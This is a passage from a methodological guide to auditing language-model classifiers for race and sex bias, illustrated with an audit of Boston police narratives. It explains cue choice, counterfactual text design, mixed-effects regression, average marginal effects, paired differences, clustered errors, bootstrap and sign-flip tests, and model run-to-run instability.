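An explicit label such as "Black male" leaves little doubt about what the auditor changed. Pronouns indicate sex almost as clearly and fit naturally into most texts, but they don't indicate race. Names and dialect are less direct, and each also conveys other information.

A name can suggest class, religion, age or nationality as well as race. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cautions that a name rarely points to a single attribute. For example, one published list includes Avrohom, Boruch and Yitzchok as typically White male names, but these also suggest that the person is Jewish. The same list's Black male names include Mamadou and Ibrahima, which also suggest a West African background.

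Dialect is a cue about whoever is speaking or writing. The officer usually writes a police note, so changing the dialect of the whole note would test the effect of the officer's background. To test the effect of the background of the person the officer met, an auditor could change only that person's quoted words. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports in its review of earlier work that models have made covertly racist decisions based on dialect alone, so the cue is worth testing.

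Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*, tested whether different cues for the same demographic group have the same effect. They took more than 14,000 requests for advice about health, salaries and the law, and added cues to the user's race and sex. The cues were explicit labels, first names from three lists, earlier conversations with users of that group, and, for race only, a translation of the request into African American Vernacular English. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2 7B and GPT-5.2.

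For each request, the researchers measured how far each cue moved the answer from the one given without any cue, then correlated these shifts between pairs of cues. A correlation of 1 means that two cues had the same pattern of effects across requests, and 0 means that their patterns were unrelated. The three name lists correlated at about 0.99, although they shared few names. Names and explicit labels correlated at 0.84. Earlier conversations correlated with the other cues at about 0.7, and dialect at only 0.49.

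The type of cue mattered more than the group. Shifts for Black and White users correlated at 0.98 when the type of cue was the same, while shifts from different cues for the same group correlated at 0.66. Some of the agreement between groups may have little to do with race, because the names and labels came in a short added line about the user, which could affect the answers whatever it contained. A placebo line, such as one giving the user's favourite colour, would have separated the two effects.

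The differences between Black and White users also depended on the cue. For the same legal advice requests, GPT-5.2 gave Black users more favourable answers than White users with some cues and less favourable answers with others. An auditor who used only one cue could have reported an effect in either direction.

This is partly because models often miss the weaker cues. Tonneau and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to guess the user's race from each request and measured how each cue changed the text's reading level, in US school grades.

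| Cue | Example | Black users identified as Black | Change in reading level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | "User is a Black male" | 99.4% | +1.6 grades |
| Dialect | "I done had" for "I have had" | 14.8% | −0.7 |
| First name | "User name is Tyrone" | 4.8% to 11.5% | +1.1 to +1.3 |
| Earlier conversation | Questions from a previous chat | 0.1% to 1.7% | +4.5 to +5.1 |

A small effect of names may therefore mean only that the model did not connect the name with a race. The model's guesses about race are an imperfect measure of this, since a model may respond to a cue without naming the race when asked, but they were consistent with its answers. On health questions, Llama 3.1 8B advised seeking care 5.9 percentage points more often when it had guessed that the user was Black rather than White. The race that the cue was meant to signal made a difference of only 0.3 points once the researchers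 accounted for the guess and the reading level. Each extra grade of reading level was separately associated with 1.3 points fewer recommendations to seek care.

These experiments concern people asking for advice, and a classifier may respond differently to a person described in a police note. Still, the findings support Tonneau and colleagues' recommendations to use several cues and to choose ones that occur in real use. For the Boston narratives, explicit labels and pronouns are a sensible choice, since officers use both and names are blanked out in the published data. But as Bellibatlu and colleagues point out, a model may respond to a name or a ZIP code even when it doesn't respond to a stated label, and an audit based on labels can't rule that out.

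### Several names per group, and every text in every version

If an audit uses one name per group, it cannot separate the effect of the group from the effect of the name. Suppose that individual names shift the flag rate by varying amounts, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, for reasons unrelated to race. With k names per group, the difference between two groups then has a standard error, the typical size of its random error, of

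4 × √(2/k) percentage points.

With one name per group, this is 5.7 points, larger than any effect reported in the Boston audit. It falls to 1.8 points with ten names and 0.8 with 50. Tonneau and colleagues took 50 names from each list for each combination of race and sex. Adding base texts doesn't help, because the same names would appear in all of them. The same reasoning applies to explicit labels, so an auditor can alternate "Black" with "African American". Tonneau and colleagues used 23 wordings.

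Every base text should appear in a version for every group. Suppose a classifier flags 50 of 100 notes, whatever the person's race. If the auditor makes Black versions of one half and White versions of the other, and the first half happens to contain 30 of the flagged notes, the flag rates will be 60% and 40%, a 20-point gap even though race has no effect. Random assignment would make such a gap less likely, but using every note in both versions rules it out. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) uses this design for its applications, so no group has weaker applications more often than another.

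*Beyond the Name* (2026) combines this design with varied wording. Its researchers wrote 20 résumés for jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each. One version has no cue. The other 30 cover five ethnic and cultural groups at three levels of cue, from explicit to subtle, with two separately written passages for each combination of group and level. The cues appear only in a final section headed "Additional Information", and the text before it is identical, character for character, in all versions of a résumé. With two passages per combination, the researchers can check whether an effect comes from the group or from one passage.

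If a rewrite fails a check, the auditor should repair it or drop that base text from every group, as Rickman did by discarding whole pairs. Dropping only the failed version would unbalance the groups by leaving them with different sets of notes.

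## How do labels become an average marginal effect?

Once a classifier has labelled every version, the auditor has a table of texts and labels. In the Boston audit, each of the 1,500 rows would give the narrative, the race and sex in that version, and whether the classifier flagged the text, meaning it labelled the text positive or inconclusive. The auditor then has to reduce these rows to a few figures, for example that "Black" lowers the flag rate by 3 percentage points compared with "unknown". Relins and colleagues did this by fitting a mixed-effects logistic regression and then converting its coefficients into average marginal effects.

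### The regression

For each vulnerability and labelling configuration, the researchers fitted the equation

log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = β₀ + β₁Raceᵢⱼ + β₂Sexᵢⱼ + uⱼ.

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability that observation i of narrative j receives a flag. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a flag. For example, a probability of 80% corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, so the log-odds is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4. A log-odds of 0 means a probability of 50%, and negative values mean less than 50%. Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, but log-odds can take any value, so the right-hand side can be a simple sum. The probability for a log-odds of x is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

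The intercept β₀ is the log-odds of a flag for a typical narrative when race and sex are both unknown. β₁Race is shorthand for four coefficients, one each for Asian, Black, Hispanic and White, and β₂Sex is shorthand for two, one for female and one for male. At most one race coefficient and one sex coefficient apply to a given text. Each coefficient is the shift in log-odds when that race or sex replaces "unknown".

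The last term, uⱼ, is a random intercept that measures how far narrative j lies above or below the typical narrative. A narrative about someone living in a tent will probably receive a homelessness flag in nearly all 15 versions, and one about a traffic stop in almost none. Without uⱼ, the regression would treat the 15 versions as unrelated texts. The regression assumes that the 100 values of uⱼ come from a common distribution with a mean of zero, and estimates their spread. According to *Risk prediction in multicentre studies when there is confounding by cluster*, researchers most often assume a normal distribution.

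Suppose β₀ is −1, the coefficient for "Black" is −0.5, the coefficient for "male" is 0.3, and one narrative has uⱼ = 2. The version about a Black man has log-odds of −1 − 0.5 + 0.3 + 2 = 0.8, which is a probability of 69%. The version about a man of unknown race has log-odds of 1.3, a probability of 79%.

The equation gives each narrative its own baseline but applies the same coefficient for "Black" to all of them. If the word made a flag more likely in some narratives and less likely in others, the regression would still give one number, somewhere between those effects.

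### From log-odds to percentage points

A coefficient of −0.5 multiplies the odds of a flag by exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. That doesn't tell a police force how many cases it would miss, because the same change in odds can mean a large or a tiny change in probability. The AME expresses the effect in percentage points, averaged over the texts:

AME(Black) = (1/N) Σ [P(flag | Black, sexᵢⱼ, uⱼ) − P(flag | race unknown, sexᵢⱼ, uⱼ)].

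The sum runs over all N rows of the data, including the versions that describe Asian or White people. For each row, the software uses the fitted equation to calculate two probabilities, one with race set to "Black" and one with race set to "unknown", keeping the sex and narrative unchanged. It subtracts the second from the first and averages the differences. *Marginal Effects for Model Objects*, by Leeper, Arnold and colleagues, describes this calculation for categorical variables. It is the manual for margins, the R package that the Boston researchers used.

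Take three texts whose log-odds of a flag are −4, 0 and 4 when race is unknown, and a coefficient of −0.5 for "Black".

| Text | Log-odds, race unknown | Probability, race unknown | Probability, Black | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear negative | −4 | 1.8% | 1.1% | −0.7 |
| Borderline | 0 | 50.0% | 37.8% | −12.2 |
| Clear positive | 4 | 98.2% | 97.1% | −1.1 |

The average marginal effect (AME) is the mean of the last column, −4.7 percentage points. The borderline text accounts for 87% of it, although the shift in log-odds is the same in every row.

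A text's probability can change by at most a quarter of the coefficient, or 12.5 points for a coefficient of 0.5. A published AME therefore implies a minimum size for the coefficient. The largest Boston effect was 5.4 points, so its coefficient must be at least 0.22 in size, which changes the odds of a flag by roughly a fifth or more. If only a few narratives were borderline, the coefficient must have been much larger.

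### Which random intercept goes into the prediction

The formula uses each text's own random intercept, uⱼ, but some software sets uⱼ to zero for every text. In the example, the borderline text is the typical one, with a random intercept of zero, so this shortcut would give an effect of −12.2 points instead of −4.7.

The effect in a typical text is −12.2, and the average effect over the texts is −4.7. Heiss (2022), in *Marginal and conditional effects for GLMMs with {marginaleffects}*, explains the difference using studies of language development that observe the same children repeatedly. A researcher can estimate the effect in one typical child or the average effect across all children. Someone who wants to know how many flags a cue adds or removes needs the average.

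A third option is to average over the whole fitted distribution of random intercepts, which covers texts that were not in the sample. In *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model*, Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015) recommend this for predictions about new clusters (here, a cluster is a base text with all its versions). They note that researchers often set the random effects to zero instead, and call this incorrect. *Mothers with higher twinning propensity had lower fertility in pre-industrial Europe* applies the same method to historical birth records, on the grounds that random effects do not simply add to the outcome when the model converts log-odds into probabilities. Averaging this way takes more computation, according to a CRAN tutorial for the R package brmsmargins.

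The choice matters more when the texts differ more in their starting levels. The next table keeps the coefficient at −0.5 and the typical text at 50% and averages over a normal distribution of random intercepts.

| Standard deviation of the random intercepts | Average effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0 (all texts alike) | −12.2 |
| 1 | −10.2 |
| 2 | −7.5 |
| 4 | −4.5 |
| 8 | −2.4 |

With a standard deviation of 4, about two thirds of the texts have a probability between 2% and 98%, and the rest are even closer to 0% or 100%. Police narratives may well be like this, because most either mention homelessness or contain no hint of it.

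The Boston paper does not describe how its AMEs treat the random intercepts, so their treatment depends on the default in margins, an R version of a command in the statistical program Stata. An example in *Package {marginme}*, the manual for a different R package, says the Stata command sets random intercepts to zero by default, so one might expect margins to do the same.

By default, margins keeps each text's own estimated intercept, so it would give −4.7 in the three-text example. Leeper and colleagues explain that margins relies on a function called prediction. For mixed-effects models, that function's code is in *R/prediction_merMod.R*, where the setting re.form defaults to NULL. According to the documentation of lme4, the package that fitted the Boston regressions, NULL includes all random effects and NA includes none.

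The effects that Relins and colleagues report are therefore almost certainly averages over their 100 narratives. That copy of the code dates from January 2020, and defaults can change. An auditor can check any version with two calls to lme4's predict function, one with every text set to "Black" and one with every text set to "unknown". The difference between the two average probabilities should match the AME from margins.

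### How the choice of texts changes the result

Borderline texts contribute most of the AME, so it depends on how many of them the auditor includes. Auditors often oversample positive cases because a random sample would contain few flags to study. Suppose an audit sample and the full set of police records contain the same three types of text as before, but in different proportions. The coefficient is −0.5 in both.

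| | Audit sample | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Clear negatives | 40% | 92% |
| Borderline texts | 30% | 5% |
| Clear positives | 30% | 3% |
| Flag rate, race unknown | 45.2% | 7.1% |
| AME in percentage points | −4.3 | −1.3 |
| Share of flags lost | 10% | 18% |

The AME in the full records is less than a third of the AME in the audit. An auditor who applied the audit's −4.3 points to the full records would report 43 flags lost per 1,000 records, when the correct number is 13. But the audit understates the share of flags lost, which is nearly twice as high in the full records because flags are much rarer there and a larger proportion of them come from borderline and clearly negative texts.

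Relins and colleagues balanced the Boston audit narratives across the four vulnerabilities, so the sample differs from ordinary records. In a random sample, models given the custom prompts typically labelled more than 90% of narratives negative. An effect of 2 or 3 percentage points in the audit could therefore be fewer points across all Boston narratives.

The average marginal effect could also be larger in ordinary records than in the audit sample. Llama 8B's labels for alcohol dependence varied a great deal between runs under the codebook prompt. Ordinary records contain many texts that are borderline for that configuration, perhaps a higher share than the audit sample does.

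One remedy is to report the AME separately for texts that the model rarely, sometimes and almost always flags. The margins software from Leeper and colleagues can do this, since it calculates effects for any subset of the data. Another remedy is to run the classifier on a random sample of ordinary records, find the share of each type, and weight the separate effects accordingly. In the example, weights of 92%, 5% and 3% turn the three changes of −0.7, −12.2 and −1.1 points into the correct figure of −1.3. The weighted figure is only as reliable as the estimates for each type of text, and 100 narratives may include only a few borderline ones.

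### What merged labels hide

Merging "inconclusive" with "positive" gives logistic regression the yes-or-no outcome it needs, but it hides any movement between the two.

The codebook shows how such movement might arise. For mental ill health, Relins and colleagues count incoherent speech as positive only if there are no other factors such as intoxication. Confused behaviour that drugs or alcohol might explain is inconclusive when there is no evidence either way. Suppose a model were quicker to suspect drugs when the person is Black. It could then label the same confused behaviour positive in the White version and inconclusive in the Black version. In 100 invented narratives, the labels might be:

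| Label | White versions | Black versions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 30 | 20 |
| Inconclusive | 10 | 20 |
| Negative | 60 | 60 |
| Flag (positive or inconclusive) | 40 | 40 |

The flag rate is 40% for both groups, so an analysis of flags finds no effect, but the rate of positive labels is 10 points lower for the Black versions.

This matters little if people review every flagged narrative. But Relins and colleagues also suggest a cheaper option for GPT-4o, in which people check only the inconclusive labels. Positive labels would then enter the statistics directly, while inconclusive ones would depend on a reviewer's judgement, so an auditor would need to know how often labels move between negative and inconclusive and how often they move between inconclusive and positive.

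The simplest solution is to fit a second regression in which only "positive" counts as yes. An ordinal regression, which treats the three labels as ordered steps, would use all the information in one model, but its standard form assumes that a cue shifts both boundaries by the same amount in log-odds. The invented labels violate that assumption because the boundary between inconclusive and negative does not move, so two separate regressions would show the pattern more clearly.

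### Effects on one combination of race and sex

The Boston equation has no interaction term, which would allow the effect of "Black" to differ between women and men. As a result, it underestimates an effect confined to Black women and assigns part of that effect to other groups.

Suppose a model flags Black women 15 percentage points less often than the other 14 combinations of race and sex, all of which it flags at the same rate. To keep the arithmetic simple, the next table fits race and sex effects to the flag rates rather than to the log-odds. All figures are percentage points relative to a person of unknown race and sex.

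| Person in the text | True effect | Estimate without an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Black woman | −15 | −8 |
| Black man | 0 | −5 |
| Black person, sex unknown | 0 | −5 |
| Woman who is not described as Black | 0 | −3 |
| Anyone else | 0 | 0 |

The published results would be an effect of −5 for "Black" and −3 for "female". Both averages include the texts about Black women, which make up one third of the texts about Black people and one fifth of the texts about women. The model disadvantages only Black women, by nearly twice the sum of the two effects, but a reader would conclude that it slightly disadvantages Black people of either sex and women of every race.

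Opposite effects can also cancel out in the average. If a model flagged Black women 6 percentage points less often and Black men 6 points more often, the estimated average effect for "Black" would be zero.

Logistic regression works on log-odds, so its estimates would differ slightly from those in the table, but it has the same limitation. Converting the coefficients into AMEs does not remove this limitation, because even an AME for "Black" calculated only for the female versions comes from an equation that uses the same "Black" coefficient for women and men.

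To test for such effects, the auditor adds a term β₃(Race × Sex) to the equation. With four named races and two named sexes, this term represents eight extra coefficients. The auditor can then compare the predicted probability for Black women with that for women of unknown race, and do the same for men. These estimates will be less precise, because each combination appears in only 100 of the 1,500 Boston texts, compared with 300 for each race. An auditor who is especially concerned about one combination should therefore choose that comparison in advance and include enough base texts to test it.

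### When most texts never change label

A regression can also become unstable if hardly any labels change. The reason is easiest to see with one run and only two versions of each text, one with "Black" and one with race unknown. According to the equation, the probability that only the Black version receives a flag is p_B(1 − p_U), where p_B and p_U are the probabilities of a flag for the two versions. The probability that only the unknown version receives one is p_U(1 − p_B). Dividing the first by the second gives

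[p_B / (1 − p_B)] / [p_U / (1 − p_U)] = exp(β),

where β is the coefficient for "Black". The text's own starting level cancels out, so this ratio is the same for every text. Let b be the number of texts in which only the Black version receives a flag, and c the number in which only the unknown version does. The natural estimate of β is then ln(b/c). Texts with the same label in both versions do not enter it at all.

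With 100 texts, the estimate can depend on one or two labels:

| b | c | Estimated coefficient | Difference in flag rates, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | −1.25 | −5 |
| 1 | 7 | −1.95 | −6 |
| 0 | 7 | minus infinity | −7 |

Between the second and third rows, one label changes and the difference in flag rates moves by one point, but the coefficient goes from −1.95 to minus infinity. Statisticians call this problem separation. In practice, the software stops at some very large negative value and may warn that the calculation has not converged, meaning it has not reached a best answer.

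Texts whose labels never change cause a second difficulty. If all 15 versions of a narrative are negative, any sufficiently low value of uⱼ fits the labels, and only the assumed normal distribution keeps the estimate finite. When most narratives are like this, the estimated spread of the random intercepts becomes very large and depends heavily on the normality assumption. That assumption is often wrong, because the texts fall into a large group of clear negatives and a smaller group of clear positives.

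The Boston regressions may have had both problems. When Relins and colleagues had GPT-4o label 500 narratives ten times each, it labeled 49% to 63% of them negative every time, depending on the vulnerability. Those were repeated runs of the same text, but they suggest that many audit narratives kept one label through all 15 versions. The researchers do not report whether all 20 regressions converged. The AME is usually steadier than the coefficient, since a very large coefficient has little effect on texts far from borderline. Even so, anyone who reruns the analysis should check for warnings before relying on the estimates.

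### The paired difference

Every narrative in the Boston audit appears with every race and sex, so an auditor can also measure the effect without a regression. For each narrative j, the auditor takes the share of flags among its Black versions and subtracts the share among its versions with race unknown. The effect is the mean of these differences over all n narratives:

dⱼ = (share flagged, Black versions) − (share flagged, race-unknown versions)

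paired difference = (1/n) Σ dⱼ.

Suppose a model labels each version of one narrative ten times. The versions about a Black woman, a Black man and a Black person of unknown sex receive 3, 5 and 4 flags, or 12 in 30 runs (40%). The matching versions with race unknown receive 5, 6 and 7 flags, or 18 in 30 (60%), so dⱼ for this narrative is −20 percentage points. With one run and two versions per text, the paired difference is the signed effect (b − c)/n.

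In the three-text example, the average probability of a flag is 50.0% with race unknown and 45.3% with "Black". Over many runs, the paired difference would therefore average about −4.7 points, the same as the AME that uses each text's own intercept. Setting the random intercepts to zero would give −12.2 points instead. In a complete and balanced design, the paired difference and the AME should always be close. If they are far apart, the regression has probably failed to converge or the software has calculated a different quantity.

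The paired difference also avoids most of the problems above. It does not assume that a cue has the same effect on every text or that the random intercepts follow a normal distribution, and it cannot fail to converge. To study Black women, the auditor compares only the two relevant versions. To study movement between "inconclusive" and "positive", the auditor counts only positive labels and repeats the calculation. The spread of the dⱼ gives a standard error, so the auditor does not need to model the repeated runs.

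The auditor can also sort the narratives by dⱼ and read those with the largest changes. This could show, for example, that a net effect of 3 points comes from a dozen narratives that all mention a bar, which may be more informative than the average. It could also reveal a faulty rewrite. The regression's prediction for a single narrative is less useful here, because it applies the shared coefficient to that narrative's starting level and doesn't show how its labels changed.

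The paired difference, like the average marginal effect, depends on the choice of texts. It also needs complete pairs. If a model fails to return a valid label for some versions, the auditor has to drop those pairs or fill in the missing labels, while a regression can use the labels that remain. A regression can also account for other differences between versions, such as the particular name or the number of words changed. If its assumption that the texts share a coefficient is roughly right, it can predict the effect for a different mix of clear and borderline texts.

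For a design as regular as the Boston one, the paired difference is the better starting point, with the regression as a second analysis. Relins and colleagues report only the regression results, but anyone could calculate the paired differences from the labels they released.

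## How much of a measured difference could be chance?

An average marginal effect is an estimate, and a second audit of the same labelling configuration would give a slightly different one. The second auditor would probably choose other base texts, and the model might label even the same texts differently on another run. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls variation from the choice of texts "data noise" and variation between runs "prediction noise".

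Most auditors want to know how a configuration treats police notes in general, so they have to allow for data noise as well. An auditor who cares only about 100 particular narratives can ignore it.

### More texts or more runs

Take the paired difference between two versions, A and B, of each of n base texts, with K runs of every version. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions, and it applies equally to two versions of a text:

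variance of the estimated effect = (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n.

Here ω² measures how much the true effect of the cue varies from text to text, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances of a single label when the model labels the same version of a text repeatedly. For a text that the model flags with probability p, that variance is p(1 − p). The standard error is the square root of the whole expression. Running the model more times on each version shrinks only the two σ² terms, while using more texts shrinks every term.

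The next table uses invented but plausible values. The true effect has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points across texts, and a single label has an average variance of 0.05 in each version.

| Base texts | Runs per version | Labels per version | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.0 |

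Labeling the same 100 texts ten times instead of once divides the standard error by about 2.5. Labeling 1,000 different texts once each takes the same number of labels but divides it by about 3.2, the square root of ten, so new texts give a more precise answer than repeated runs. Another tenfold increase in runs divides the standard error by only a further 1.5, and no number of runs on these 100 texts can bring it below 0.8 points.

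Repeated runs are still worthwhile when base texts are scarce. Wang compared pairs of language models on standard tests and found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise, so averaging several answers to each question made the comparisons much more sensitive.

An auditor can sometimes remove prediction noise. If the model gives its label in the first token, Miller recommends using the probability of that token instead of drawing a label at random. This would not work with the Boston prompts, because the model must write notes before it gives a label, and the notes vary between runs.

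### Why 1,500 versions are not 1,500 cases

The Boston audit labelled 15 versions of each of 100 narratives, or 1,500 texts in total. When all 15 versions of a narrative receive the same label, those labels provide little more information about police notes in general than one label would.

Statisticians call such a group of related observations a cluster, and a clustered standard error accounts for the similarity within each group. The correction can be large. For real results on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller calculated a clustered standard error of 1.34, three times the 0.44 that came from treating every question as independent.

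Comparing versions of the same narrative cancels out the narrative's starting level, but narratives can also differ in how they respond to a cue. Suppose that in 3 of 100 narratives the word "Black" always removes the flag, whether the person is female, male or of unknown sex, and that it changes nothing in the other 97. The effect is −3 percentage points. Its apparent precision depends on what the auditor counts as a separate case:

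| Unit counted as a separate case | Number of cases | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base text | 100 | −6.4 to +0.4 | 0.25 |
| Pair of versions (Black and race unknown) | 300 | −4.9 to −1.1 | 0.004 |
| Pair of labels, with ten identical runs | 3,000 | −3.6 to −2.4 | below 0.000001 |

All three rows describe the same labels, and the p-values come from the sign-flip test explained below. Only the row for base texts supports a conclusion about police notes in general. Another sample of 100 narratives could easily have contained none of these unusual cases, or six, and relabelling the original three doesn't show how much that number varies between samples.

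The random intercepts in the Boston regressions account for part of this problem. But the regressions have no random slope, which would let the effect of "Black" differ between narratives, so they treat the three Black versions of a narrative as separate evidence about one shared effect. If the effect does differ between narratives, the confidence intervals will be too narrow. An auditor can add a random slope or calculate the uncertainty by treating each narrative, with all its versions, as one unit. A model with a random slope is harder to fit when few labels change.

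This mistake appears to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that can help avoid the mistake. It works from a table of individual test items and supports paired and clustered comparisons.

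### The delta method and the bootstrap

Relins and colleagues report a standard error and a 95% confidence interval for each AME. The margins package calculates them with the delta method, which converts uncertainty about the regression coefficients into uncertainty about the AME. If only one coefficient, β, is uncertain, then

SE(AME) ≈ |slope of the AME with respect to β| × SE(β),

where SE stands for standard error. The slope is the amount by which the AME changes when β changes slightly.

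The three-text example in the previous section had log-odds of −4, 0 and 4, a coefficient of −0.5 for "Black" and an AME of −4.7 percentage points. The slope of the AME with respect to the coefficient is the average of p(1 − p) over the three Black versions, which is 0.091. If the coefficient's standard error is 0.2, the AME's is 0.091 × 0.2 = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from −8.3 to −1.1 percentage points.

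With several coefficients, the software finds the slope for each one and collects the slopes in a list g. It combines them with a table V, which records the variance of each coefficient and how their errors move together:

variance of the AME ≈ gᵀVg.

The delta method treats a curve as a straight line over the range of likely coefficients. This causes little error in the example, where recalculating the AME at both ends of the coefficient's own interval gives −8.2 to −1.0. A more serious limitation is that the method takes V from the regression, so if the regression treats repeated labels as independent, the AME's standard error will also be wrong. The method can also fail badly when so few labels change that the coefficient is unstable.

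The bootstrap avoids these assumptions by imitating a new choice of base texts. The procedure for 100 narratives is as follows:

1. Draw 100 narratives at random from the original 100, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep every version and every run of each narrative that was drawn.
3. Calculate the effect in this new sample.
4. Repeat the process 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

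In the example with three unusual narratives, some of the new samples contain none of the three and others contain seven copies. The bootstrap interval is about −7 to 0, close to the −6.4 to +0.4 in the table. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average like this, because the standard error of the paired differences gives nearly the same answer. The bootstrap is more useful for an AME from a regression, where the auditor can refit the model to each new sample.

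In a bootstrap, the auditor must resample whole narratives, because resampling individual versions would again treat versions of the same narrative as independent. Relins and colleagues used a bootstrap with 10,000 samples to measure how consistent the labels were across runs, but they took the intervals for their demographic effects from the regression. Bootstrap intervals are rough when there are few base texts. Bellibatlu and colleagues call an interval approximate when it is based on about 12 clusters or fewer.

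### The sign-flip test

A sign-flip permutation test gives a p-value without a regression. If the cue has no effect, the labels "Black" and "unknown" are interchangeable, so a text's paired difference was as likely to be +20 points as −20. The test reverses the signs of the differences in every possible combination and calculates the mean each time. The p-value is the share of combinations whose mean is at least as far from zero as the observed mean.

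Six base texts give 2⁶ = 64 combinations of signs. Even if all six differences point the same way, two combinations are at least as extreme as the real result: the original signs and their complete reversal. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/64, or 0.031. Running the same six texts thousands of times would not lower this minimum. Adding texts with a difference of exactly zero would not lower it either, because reversing the sign of zero changes nothing, so the example with 3 unusual narratives among 100 has a p-value of 2/8, or 0.25.

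*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* shows how much the choice of unit of analysis can matter. In one part of the audit, models rated the pain of patients in six invented cases from 0 to 10. Gemma 3 12B rated pain 0.117 points higher, on average, for patients with Hispanic women's names than for patients with White men's names. Across 60 pairs of answers, the 95% interval was 0.05 to 0.20 and the p-value was 0.015. With the six cases as the unit, the interval widened to 0.00 to 0.28, and the smallest possible p-value was 0.031. The researchers therefore relied mainly on a separate set of 50 cases.

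With 50 or 100 texts there are too many combinations to list, so the software tries a random selection, which adds a small error. In the pain audit, one p-value, already corrected for multiple tests, moved from 0.064 to 0.044 between two analyses of the same data because the software had drawn different combinations. This changed the result from non-significant to significant. The researchers then increased the number of combinations from 10,000 to 200,000 and fixed the random draws for each comparison.

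The sign-flip test also suggests that the Boston regressions used all ten labels per text rather than one consensus label. The paper reports a significant drop of 2.07 percentage points in homelessness flags for one of the named races, compared with "unknown", when Llama 70B used the custom prompt. With one label per text, that is a net change of about 6 labels among 300. The p-value would be lowest if only six narratives changed, all in the same direction. It would then be 0.031, well above the threshold of roughly 0.0004 for significance after the Holm-Bonferroni correction for 120 tests.

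One label per text could hardly have produced that result, so the regression probably included all ten labels for each text. The effect might still be real, for example if "unknown" slightly raised the chance of a flag in dozens of narratives. Anyone could use the released labels to check this by calculating the difference for each narrative and running the sign-flip test on the 100 values.

### The smallest effect an audit can detect

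The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study has a high chance of detecting, conventionally 80%. For a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, it is about 2.8 standard errors.

The figure of 2.8 standard errors is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. An estimate counts as significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true effect, so if the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors from zero, about half of all audits would fail to detect it. If the true effect were 0.84 standard errors farther from zero, 80% of audits would detect it.

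With the invented values used earlier, labelling 100 texts once gives a standard error of 3.3 points, so the audit could reliably detect only effects of about 9 points or more. Labelling each version of those texts ten times lowers this minimum to 3.6 points, and labelling 1,000 texts once lowers it to 2.9.

Miller gives a similar example with 198 questions. Increasing the answers per question from one to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. If the ten answers were independent evidence, it would fall to about 4.2.

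For the three unusual narratives, the standard error is 1.7 points and the minimum detectable effect is 4.8 points. If the true effect were 3 points, only about 4 in 10 such audits would find it significant. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 256 base texts, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of texts. Correcting for multiple tests would require even more texts. An audit of 100 narratives that finds no significant effect may therefore be weak evidence against effects of 2 or 3 points. Readers can judge this only if the auditor reports the minimum detectable effect.

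### How often a model disagrees with itself

An auditor who reports flip rates also has to measure the instability floor by labelling the same version several times and comparing every pair of runs. If k of R runs produce a flag, k(R − k) of the R(R − 1)/2 pairs disagree. The woman's version of the bus shelter note is very unstable. It was flagged in 4 of 10 runs, so 4 × 6 = 24 of the 45 pairs (53%) disagree.

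Bellibatlu and colleagues followed their pilot with a larger measurement of this kind. They gave the model, which they call a clinical agent, 16 invented patient cases and ran each one ten times, unchanged. The model again made six yes-or-no decisions per case, such as whether to admit the patient. Runs of the same case disagreed in 374 of 4,320 comparisons, a floor of 8.7% (95% interval 5.6% to 11.7%).

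The floor differed widely between decisions. It was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled substances. The prompt gave no criteria for the caution decision, so part of its instability may come from a vague question. The disagreement was also confined to 21 of the 96 combinations of case and decision. The other 75 had the same answer in all ten runs.

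The researchers repeated the measurement with five more models. They also set the temperature to zero on four models that they ran on their own computer. In a separate analysis, they replaced single answers with the majority answer from five runs and measured how often two such majorities disagreed.

| Model | Floor, single answers | Floor, temperature 0 | Floor, majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
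| Qwen3 4B | 2.5% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet | 6.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | not tested | 5.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.5% | 0% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% | 0% | 11.3% |
| Phi-3 mini | 23.7% | 2.7% | 15.2% |

Model size does not explain the pattern. The two smallest models of known size, Qwen3 4B and Phi-3 mini, have the lowest and highest floors. An auditor therefore has to measure the floor for the configuration in use. The measured floor also depends on the number of cases. An earlier pass with only four cases gave a floor of 13.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

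Setting the temperature to zero removed the disagreement on three of the four local models. It was less effective on a seventh model, gpt-oss-20b, which the researchers accessed through a commercial service and whose floor fell from 10.0% at temperature 1 to 2.4%. Majority voting removed 39% of the floor for Claude Haiku 4.5, with an interval of 18% to 64%.

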